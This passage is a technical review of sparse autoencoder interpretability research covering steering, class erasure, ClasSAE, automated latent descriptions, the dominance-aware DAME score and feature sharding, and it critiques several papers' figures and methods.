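The paper reports that selection by ΔC improved on selection by output score by 52.52%, and the abstract Wang and colleagues published at a 2026 conference repeats the figure. However, the scores in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, an average of 30%. The 52.52% seems to be a difference in percentage points. Compared with using all latents, selection by ΔC raised the score by 128% on average and selection by output score raised it by 75%, a difference of about 53 points.

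Even the 30% may be too high. For each SAE, the researchers formed several sets of latents with extreme values of ΔC, some containing only one latent. They measured how well each set steered and kept the best. Choosing the best of several small sets raises the result even if ranking latents by ΔC is uninformative. They used sets of the same size for both methods, but a fairer test would choose the set on one group of prompts and measure its steering on another.

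The correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score from selection was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective latents, but the percentage gain doesn't measure how well an SAE steers after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.3 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, yet its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%. Interpretability could therefore still predict steering among the selected latents, even though it doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from selection.

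### One latent can have different effects in different contexts

The output score and ΔC each use one neutral prompt, so they cannot show whether a latent has the same effect on other prompts. Removing a latent always shifts its own layer's activations opposite to its decoder direction, but later layers process this shift together with the rest of the text, so the effect on the logits can vary with the context.

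Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation in Gemma-2-2B. They removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded the change in all the logits each time, which gives a vector $\Delta_i$ for context *i*. They summarize how well the *n* changes agree by the average cosine similarity between them:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

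A value of *C* near 1 means the latent affects the same tokens in the same way everywhere. If *C* is low, further tests check for a simpler pattern, such as effects that reverse direction or form a few groups.

The researchers compared two kinds of latent. "Value-like" latents are associated with fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to. "Pointer-like" latents are associated with an operation whose result depends on the text, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. Few latents of either kind had one consistent effect. The effects of value-like latents more often had some structure, though they usually spread over several directions, while the effects of pointer-like latents were mostly diffuse.

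A latent with diffuse effects can still be important. In one task, the text assigned labels to pairs of arbitrary words and the model had to find the right label. Removing nine latents together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activation rates and strengths left it at 94% on average. This makes sense for a latent that helps look up a label. Removing it lowers the logit of whichever label is correct, such as "find" in one case and "our" in another. The latent has one function, which removing it breaks, but raising its activation will not make the model write any particular word.

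The way the study selected latents may partly explain the difference between the groups. Pointer-like latents had to be active on at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the answer was, so their effects on individual tokens were likely to vary. The value-like set for one SAE contained 12,900 latents, a fifth of the dictionary, and many of these may have had little to do with countries. Hoang and colleagues also measured the effects of removing latents, which is a much smaller change than those used for steering. A latent with inconsistent effects when removed might still push strongly towards one concept when greatly amplified.

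### What the weights show

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, try to predict a latent's function from its weights, without running the model on any text. They apply the logit lens to its decoder direction to estimate which tokens the latent promotes, and compare its encoder direction with the input token embeddings to estimate which tokens activate it.

Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its tokens pass three tests. The top ten must have similar spellings and similar vectors, and the scores of the top 100 must have low entropy, so that a few tokens stand out. On average, 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests on the tokens they promote. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, so they don't show that three quarters of latents have no meaning. Liu and Deng set each cut-off so that half of the latents in one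 chosen layer would pass that test. In that layer, an eighth of the latents would pass all three tests if the tests were independent, and half if they were equivalent. The pattern across layers is more reliable, because it changed little when they moved the cut-offs.

In Llama-3.1-8B, latents in early layers tended to match the tokens that activate them, while those in late layers matched the tokens they promote, which agrees with the input and output scores. In Gemma 2, however, latents in the first layers also seemed to promote coherent sets of tokens. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to calculate logits, so an early latent that represents the word "primary" looks as if it promotes "primary", even if it only records that the word has occurred. This probably explains how a latent can have a clear list of tokens and an output score near zero.

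Liu and Deng checked their predictions by removing latents. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a semantic latent changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For other latents with decoder directions of matched length, the change was 0.02 to 0.13. A change of 0.8 alters a token's odds relative to another token by a factor of about 2.2. They tested each latent on the text that activates it most, so the results show that a latent can affect its token, but not that it does so reliably.

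Other latents act mainly through attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between positions in a text. Some affect which earlier words a position attends to, and others affect how much attention a position receives. In each set of tests, removing a latent identified from the weights as a specialist in directing attention changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much, at the median, as removing a matched latent. The logit lens cannot detect these effects, so a latent with an incoherent list of tokens may still be important in the model, but it would be a poor choice for making the model write a particular word.

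### Erasing a class

Activation rate and label entropy are more useful for erasure than for steering, because removing a latent can change only images where it was active. The latent's recall therefore limits how much of the target class the edit can affect, and how often it fires on other classes limits the damage there. The table applies this to the three invented latents from earlier, on a dataset with 100 images in each of 1,000 classes.

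| Latent removed | Images of the target class affected, at most | Other images affected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Class detector | 90 of 100 | 10 |
| Partial detector | 9 of 100 | 1 |
| Broad feature | 40 of 100 | 1,960 |

Removing the partial detector is safe but has almost no effect, since at least 91 of the 100 images stay exactly as recognisable as before. Removing the broad feature can disturb 49 other classes, even if it responds to a single concept such as yellow. Only the class detector is a good target, and removing it may still fail if the model has other evidence for the class. These limits do not apply to steering upwards, which adds a latent's direction to inputs where the latent was inactive.

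If several latents cover a class, an editor has to find them all and remove them together. The usual approach is to train an SAE and then search it for latents related to the class, but this search can miss some. In absorption, for example, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs, so removing only the general latent won't edit the class on those inputs.

### Training latents to belong to classes

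*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by giving the SAE class labels during training. Besides its encoder and decoder, the SAE learns a matrix with a row for each latent and a column for each class. An entry near 1 means that the latent "claims" the class, and an entry near 0 means that it does not. Latents can claim at most 40 classes on average, so a specialist latent may claim one class and a generalist many more.

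For each training image, the method calculates the fraction of active latents that are assigned to the image's class. If 380 latents are active and 285 of them are assigned to "school bus", the score for that class is 0.75. Training raises the score of the correct class relative to the others while keeping the reconstruction accurate. It can do this by changing the assignments or by changing which latents fire. A latent assigned to a class doesn't have to fire on every image of that class, so different pictures of buses can use different latents.

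Stępień and colleagues derive which claims would be best if the encoder were fixed. Using $r_c$ for the fraction of class *c* on which a latent fires and assuming that every image activates the same number of latents, their result comes down to a simple rule: a latent should claim a class when $r_c$ is above a threshold θ that is the same for all latents and classes. They state the rule in terms of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares $r_c$ with the latent's overall activation rate *p*:

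$$\mathrm{PMI}(c) = \ln\frac{r_c}{p} > \ln\theta - \ln p$$

The PMI threshold therefore falls as the activation rate rises. If θ is 0.3, a latent that fires on 0.1% of images needs a PMI above 5.7 to be assigned a class, while one that fires on 10% needs a PMI above only 1.1. Both have to fire on more than 30% of the class, so the lower threshold is no more lenient. A single PMI cut-off for all latents would favour rare ones, including partial detectors that are nearly useless for erasure.

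The rule has problems with latents that fire very often or very rarely. A latent that fires on half of all images could claim a class on which it fires less often than usual, because its threshold would be −0.5. A rare latent that covers only a small part of each class would claim nothing. Stępień and colleagues expected this second problem but did not see it in practice. The rule only approximates what ClasSAE learns, because their proof uses a simpler training objective than most of their experiments and because the encoder changes along with the claims during real training.

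### How well ClasSAE isolates a class

The researchers trained ClasSAE on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet, with 16,384 latents. They tested erasure with targeted probe perturbation, which uses a separate classifier (probe) for each class. The test removes the latents most relevant to one class and measures how much further accuracy falls for that class's probe than for the others. Each probe makes a yes-or-no classification, with equal numbers of examples for each answer, so a fall from perfect accuracy to guessing would give a score of about 0.5 if the other probes' accuracy didn't change.

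| Latents removed per class | BatchTopK SAE | Standard SAE | ClasSAE Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.428 | 0.064 |
| 200 | 0.266 | 0.465 | 0.479 |
| 600 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 0.517 |

(The BatchTopK SAE limits the total number of active latents in a batch of images, and the standard SAE uses a penalty on activations. ClasSAE Hard is the version that Stępień and colleagues recommend.)

With 600 latents removed, ClasSAE Hard scored 0.517 and the best ordinary SAE scored 0.432. But removing 600 favours ClasSAE. Each of its 16,384 latents is associated with 40 classes on average, which gives about 655 latents per class, so the edit removes most of a class's latents. In an ordinary SAE, fewer latents carry the information about a class, so the same edit also removes latents that matter for other classes. With each method at its best setting, the ordinary SAEs would reach 0.465 and ClasSAE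 Hard's lead would shrink to about 0.05.

Removing 20 latents nearly erased the class in ordinary SAEs, but in ClasSAE hundreds of other latents still identified it. An individual ClasSAE latent may therefore have a clear label and fire on most of its class, yet removing it would make almost no difference.

ClasSAE also reconstructed CLIP's vectors less accurately than the BatchTopK SAE. The recommended version explained 91.0% of their variance, compared with 97.3%, so it left more than three times as much unexplained. Shuffling the class labels raised the variance explained by another version of ClasSAE from 93.4% to 97.7%, so the loss came from organising the latents by class. Any information missing from the reconstruction is also missing from the edited model, unless the editor adds the reconstruction error back.

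There is better evidence that ClasSAE can spare other classes. One test used a single classifier for all the classes and a gentler edit, which weakened latents according to their PMI with the target class. Accuracy on the remaining classes fell by 1.1 percentage points with ClasSAE Hard and 5.5 with the standard SAE. For the target class, though, the published results show only how much more each SAE erased than it did when the researchers shuffled the PMI scores among the selected latents. An SAE whose latents were all equally good targets would score zero on this measure, even if it erased the class completely.

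### Dependence on a single latent

*SALVE* found that some classes depend more strongly on their main latent than others. It expresses this dependence as a suppression threshold, which is how far one has to turn down that latent before the classifier stops recognising the class.

The threshold depends on how much the dominant latent contributes to the winning class's lead. Suppose the score for "hen" is 4 points above the score for the next class, and the latent contributes 5 points to this lead. Reducing its activation by 80% removes the lead. If the latent contributes only 3 points, the classifier will still answer "hen" with the latent switched off. Removing the lead would then require a negative activation a third as large as the original. Both latents could have perfect precision and recall for hens, so distinguishing them requires testing the model.

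### Erasure in image generators

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, are a more demanding test because a bad edit can spoil the picture. *SAeUron* (2025), by Cywiński and Deja, trains an SAE on a diffusion model and scores the SAE's latents to find those associated with an unwanted concept. It then removes these latents or scales them by a negative number to push the model away from the concept.

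*Look but don't touch with sparse autoencoders for unlearning in diffusion models* (2026), by Cassano and colleagues, agrees that SAEs are good at finding where a concept is represented, but argues against removing the latents directly. As Stępień and colleagues summarize it, removal produces activations unlike those the model normally computes, which causes visible artefacts. Cassano and colleagues therefore use the latents only to locate the concept, and edit by swapping patches. If they are right, even a latent that fires on exactly the right parts of every image can be better for locating a concept than for erasing it.

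This problem is easy to miss in a classifier because its output is only a choice of class. An edit could push the activations far outside their normal range and still pass the test, as long as the classifier stopped predicting the target class and still predicted the others.

### What to check before an edit

The conditions differ for steering and erasure, and only one of them concerns how narrowly a latent fires.

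| Edit | Condition | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Amplifying the latent makes the intended words more likely | The latent for "primary" mostly produced "school" |
| Steering | The effect is similar in different contexts | Latents for looking up a label affected a different word each time |
| Erasure | The latents removed cover most of the class | Removing 20 ClasSAE latents left the class easy to recognise |
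| Erasure | They seldom fire on other classes | Removing 600 latents from a BatchTopK SAE hardly singled out the target class |
| Erasure | The model has too little other evidence to recognise the class | Suppression thresholds in *SALVE* differ between classes |
| Both | The edited activations stay close to normal ones | Removing latents caused artefacts in diffusion models |

The first condition is the easiest to check because the output score takes one run of the model per latent on a short prompt. Testing consistency takes many prompts, and testing erasure also requires labeled examples of both the target class and the classes to be preserved. It therefore makes sense to start by discarding latents with little effect on the output when steering, and those with low recall when erasing a class.

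## Why a monosemantic feature may still explain little

Researchers explain an output in terms of features by estimating how much each feature contributed to it. Suppose a classifier outputs "school bus", and a latent for yellow accounts for a fifth of the difference between that label's score and the next highest. Even if the latent responds only to yellow, four fifths of the difference is still unexplained. A good explanation therefore depends on the whole set of features as well as on what each one means.

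### What the set of features needs

Individual words are usually poor units for explaining a language model's output. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "Socrates" in the argument that Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, and therefore Socrates is mortal. If we know only that "Socrates" mattered, we can't tell whether it mattered as a name, as the subject of a premise, as a step in a pattern of reasoning, or because of its capital letter. Latents could separate these roles. The paper proposes five criteria that a dictionary of latents should meet.

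| Criterion | What it requires | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | Each latent represents one concept | We can't tell which concept contributed |
| Non-redundancy | Each concept has one latent | One contribution appears under several names |
| Completeness | Every concept has a latent | Part of the reason is missing |
| No dead units | Every latent fires on something | Part of the dictionary goes to waste |
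| Per-input sparsity | Few latents fire on any one input | The explanation is too long to read |

Dictionary size affects the first four. If there are fewer latents than concepts, some concepts go missing or several share a latent. If there are more, some latents duplicate others or never fire. Sparsity is a separate requirement, because nobody could understand an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term were clear. Some SAEs produce explanations this long. Gated SAEs, one design in the study, had a median of 1,383 active latents per token, more than the number of dimensions in the activations they were meant to simplify.

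The dead-unit criterion seems less important for explanation than the others. A latent that never fires can't appear in an explanation, so it does no harm unless the dictionary lacks a concept that the latent could have represented.

Monosemanticity can also conflict with completeness, so the SAE with the clearest latents may leave the most unexplained. Zhang and Wang measured how well descriptions of an SAE's latents predicted their activations, and how well the language model performed when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its own activations. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.66 overall and −0.88 for SAEs with 4,096 latents. Differences in sparsity probably explain much of this, because a sparser SAE tends to have latents that are easier to describe but reconstructs less of the activation.

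### How automatic interpretation scores a feature

An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers use language models to describe them. Zhang and Wang trace the standard method to 2023 work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. GPT-4 read five excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation on each token given as a whole number from 0 to 10, and wrote a description. Given only that description, it then predicted the neuron's activation on every token of new excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher.

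Predicting a latent's activation on every token is expensive. In a later method from EleutherAI, a research group, a language model predicts only whether a whole excerpt activates the latent. Combined with cheaper, openly available models, this reduced the estimated cost of scoring 1.5 million latents from about $200,000 to $1,300.

Both methods test whether a description predicts activations. Zhang and Wang point out that a latent with five unrelated triggers can score highly if the description lists all five. Limiting the length of descriptions helps only a little, because a description of two unrelated triggers, such as "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles", is short enough for almost any limit.

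Descriptions can also be too broad. If a latent fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop", the description "stop" covers all its activations and can score well under the original method, even though the latent doesn't fire on most uses of the word.

### A latent that the test never tests

A test on random tokens can also give a perfect score to an incomplete or wrong description of a latent that rarely fires. Zhang and Wang show this with a hypothetical latent that fires on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If the test uses 1,000 random tokens, there is a 90% chance that the latent fires on none of them. In that case, someone who had noticed only the Socrates examples could describe it as a latent for Socrates, correctly predict no activation on every token, and get a perfect score. A description that mentioned only bananas would do just as well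 if no bananas came up. A latent that fires on nearly every token has the opposite problem, because the test then contains no inputs that fail to activate it.

Including enough examples of both kinds solves part of the problem. Suppose a test has ten excerpts that activate the latent, five for each trigger, and ten that do not. The description that mentions only Socrates is now right on 15 of the 20, while one that mentions both triggers is right on all 20. The test can therefore detect an incomplete description. But the complete description scores no lower than an accurate description of a latent with one meaning, so we still can't use the score to count meanings.

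If Socrates activates the latent more strongly than Los Angeles does, a test that uses only the strongest activating examples may leave out Los Angeles. PRISM reduces this risk by sampling from a wider range of activations and generating several descriptions.

### Weighting latents by how often they fire

Researchers usually score an SAE by averaging the scores of randomly chosen latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this average can be misleading, because it hardly penalises an SAE for a few latents that fire very often but are hard to interpret. They explored weighting each latent's score by how often the latent fires instead.

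Weighting latents by how often they fire can change their average score a lot. Suppose an SAE has 990 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and ten that each fire on half of all tokens and score 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.90, but the frequency-weighted average is 0.57. About six latents are active on an average token, and five of them are from the poorly described group. The weighted average is therefore closer to what someone would find when trying to explain an output.

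The weights depend on the text used to measure frequency. When Smith and colleagues compared SAEs for a chat model, latents that fired often in chats counted for more. This makes sense if the goal is to explain chats, but the same SAE could get a different score on code. Frequency also doesn't measure how strongly a latent activates, so a latent that is always weakly active gets more weight than one that is often strongly active.

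### Dominance

Zhang and Wang use a measure that takes strength into account. A latent's dominance on an input *x* is its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three latents are active with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. A latent's mean dominance is its average share over all inputs, including those where it is inactive.

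Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, a large share for ten latents out of thousands. The concentration is clearer over all inputs, where 3.3% of latents supplied half of the total activation in the median SAE.

Among the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 Small, sparser ones had higher dominance in 17 of the 18 combinations of design and width, although each combination included only three SAEs. Zhang and Wang suggest that sparsity may concentrate computation in fewer latents. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though, because a latent's share rises when fewer others are active. For example, each latent's share is 5% when 20 are equally active and 1% when 100 are.

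They also describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation. That claim is stronger than the measure supports, because some dense latents barely affect the choice of the next token. Comparing activations also assumes that the decoder directions have the same length.

### The dominance-aware score

Zhang and Wang combine dominance with a different test of descriptions in their Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). They rank an SAE's latents by mean dominance, divide them into quarters and sample 20 from each quarter. Only latents that fire in at least 80 excerpts are eligible.

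A small language model, Mistral-7B, writes a description of a latent from the 20 excerpts with the highest activation, without seeing the activation values. The same model then uses the description to rank three other excerpts, one each with high, medium and low activation. The latent's score is the fraction of 20 such rankings that the model gets entirely right. Random guessing would score 17%. An SAE's scores can be reported for each quarter or averaged, weighted by dominance.

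Every question includes an excerpt that activates the latent, so the model can no longer always predict "does not fire". However, the high and medium excerpts both come from the stronger half of those available. Suppose a latent responds only to Socrates, but how strongly it fires depends on something the description doesn't mention. The model can use the description to identify the weakest excerpt but has to guess the order of the other two, which gives a score of about 50%. A latent for Socrates and Los Angeles could get the same score if its description mentioned both.

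Zhang and Wang acknowledge that good predictions don't show how many concepts a latent has. To compare DAME with other scores, they invented 80 latents and wrote two descriptions of each, one correct and one with the high and medium activations reversed. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 latents. A test that predicts activation in steps did so for 67, and tests that predict only whether a latent fires did so for at most 22. This is good evidence that DAME is sensitive to activation strength, but both descriptions gave the same triggers, so the comparison doesn't show how many concepts a latent has either.

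### Whether dominant latents are less interpretable

The most dominant quarter of latents averaged a score of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest, and scored lower in 65% of the SAEs. The gap is small and varied between groups of SAEs.

| Language model | Source of the SAEs | Most dominant quarter | Other three quarters | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Public (SAEBench) | 61.3% | 67.6% | −6.3 |
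| Gemma-2-2B | Public (CanRager) | 63.1% | 67.8% | −4.7 |
| TinyStories | Trained for the study | 64.9% | 68.0% | −3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Public (SAEBench) | 60.7% | 63.5% | −2.8 |
| GPT-2 Small | Public (JBloom) | 66.5% | 67.9% | −1.4 |
| OPT-125M | Trained for the study | 44.0% | 43.4% | +0.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | Trained for the study | 65.3% | 62.6% | +2.7 |

In a panel of 28 SAEs, the gap was between 4.1 and 4.8 points whether the prompt limited descriptions to 15, 30 or 60 words. A gap of about 2 points remained when Zhang and Wang compared dominant latents with others that fired about as often. The size of the gap is less certain, because in six SAEs with unusually large gaps, the average ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on which language models wrote the descriptions and ranked the excerpts.

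Zhang and Wang took two SAEs in which dominant latents scored 12 and 10 points lower on DAME than other latents, and retested the same latents with a measure of only whether they fired. The gap disappeared. They conclude that the simpler test misses a problem with dominant latents. But we would also expect this result if the descriptions predicted *when* dominant latents fire as well as they did for other latents, and were worse only at predicting how strongly. In that case, the dominant latents would not necessarily have more meanings.

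An experiment with artificial data provides better evidence of mixing, because it used 128 known concepts and no language model. For each latent, the researchers measured how much more strongly it correlated with its best-matching concept than with the next best. This difference was significantly smaller for dominant latents in 71 of 105 SAEs. Dominant latents also correlated more strongly with the presence of *either* of two concepts than with any single concept, as we would expect of mixed latents. Less dominant latents showed the same pattern, so mixing occurred among them too.

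### Several latents with the same effect

Zhang and Wang also found that dominant latents were more redundant. They counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Two latents can be redundant even if they rarely fire together. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent for definite articles fired 316 times and a latent for possessives such as "whose" fired 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations in contexts where neither latent was active raised the logit of "aim" by about 0.6 on average. The two resulting changes to the model's output had a similarity of 0.94.

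Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. Each latent can have a narrow and accurate description, but an explanation that lists only those descriptions would suggest that articles and possessives affect the output in different ways. The same could happen with a concept such as colour if one latent represented it in one kind of sentence and another represented it elsewhere. The explanation would emphasise the kind of sentence and could miss the shared role of colour.

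Sharding is probably not the main form of redundancy. Only 21.5% of latent pairs with similar decoder directions fired at mostly separate positions, and the pair for articles and possessives is only one case examined in detail.

### Descriptions that fail on new inputs

A description may also score well only because the test contains few inputs that would reveal its mistakes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, by Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, looks for such inputs by hand. It uses public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents per layer and descriptions written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

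| Description of the latent | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | Also fires on "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Also fires on "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Also fires on a photograph's exposure |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Fires on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone |
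| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Fires on 96.67% of tokens |

The first two latents appear to respond to the letter sequences "coff" and "mor", so each may have one coherent trigger but a wrong description. A test on ordinary text could miss this. If "coffee" occurs 50 times as often as "coffin", a description that mentions only coffee fails to predict about 2% of the latent's activations. Tests of feature sensitivity wouldn't reveal the error either, because they measure only whether a latent fails to activate on inputs that fit its description.

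Latents with identical descriptions could still behave differently. Three latents in different layers were all labeled "references to coffee", yet they fired on different parts of the same text about coffee, and steering with them had different effects.

These examples show that a plausible description can be wrong, but not how often. Ronge and colleagues were looking for problems and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They also found descriptions that held up. For example, a latent described as representing regret, mourning and sadness fired on words such as "grief" and "sorrow", and amplifying it made the model continue cheerful prompts sadly.

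### Describing what a latent does to the output

The descriptions above all come from the inputs that activate a latent. To explain an output, we also need to know what the latent does once it is active. Ronge and colleagues therefore say that a latent represents a concept only if it fires reliably when the concept is present and changing its activation changes the concept's role in the output.

Sometimes the two kinds of evidence agree. Suppressing the "exposure" latent made the model avoid the word "exposure" in a sentence about photography, as the latent's activations would suggest. Suppressing the "coff" latent made it write "casket" instead of "coffin". In both cases, the effect on the output supported the new description over the automatic one.

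What activates a latent sometimes differs from what the latent changes, as it did for the "primary" and "hair" latents in the steering tests. An explanation of an output should then describe both. Describing effects would also show that the latents for articles and possessives do much the same thing.

An output-based description can be wrong too. Researchers can test it by using it to predict which tokens will become more likely when they raise the latent's activation, but the prediction may hold for only some prompts. A list of promoted tokens would also be a poor description of a latent that acts mainly through attention.

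### When a partial explanation is enough

We don't always need a complete explanation. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to a chat model, using harmful examples from one dataset and harmless ones from another. They examined the latents that best separated the two datasets and found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. A classifier could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm, so they made the formatting consistent before continuing.

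Each latent only had to suggest something to check, so the latents did not have to cover everything the model used or have perfect descriptions. Anyone can do the checking without an SAE, for example by counting brackets. For this purpose, an imperfect description wastes little more than the time it takes to check a wrong suggestion.

The argument doesn't support claims that a dataset is free of such problems, because an incomplete dictionary may have no latent for the problem that matters. It is also unclear how much the SAE added. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the formatting differences without it, given more time, and they cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which simpler methods were about as effective.

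The SAE was less useful for detecting harmful requests. The test included new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on one SAE latent could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents could fit them, but performed distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

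One possible reason is that the model does not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case we should not expect any latent to match it. But Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, and it too did worse on the new jailbreaks than a probe on the original activations. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and better descriptions of the latents could not have restored that information.
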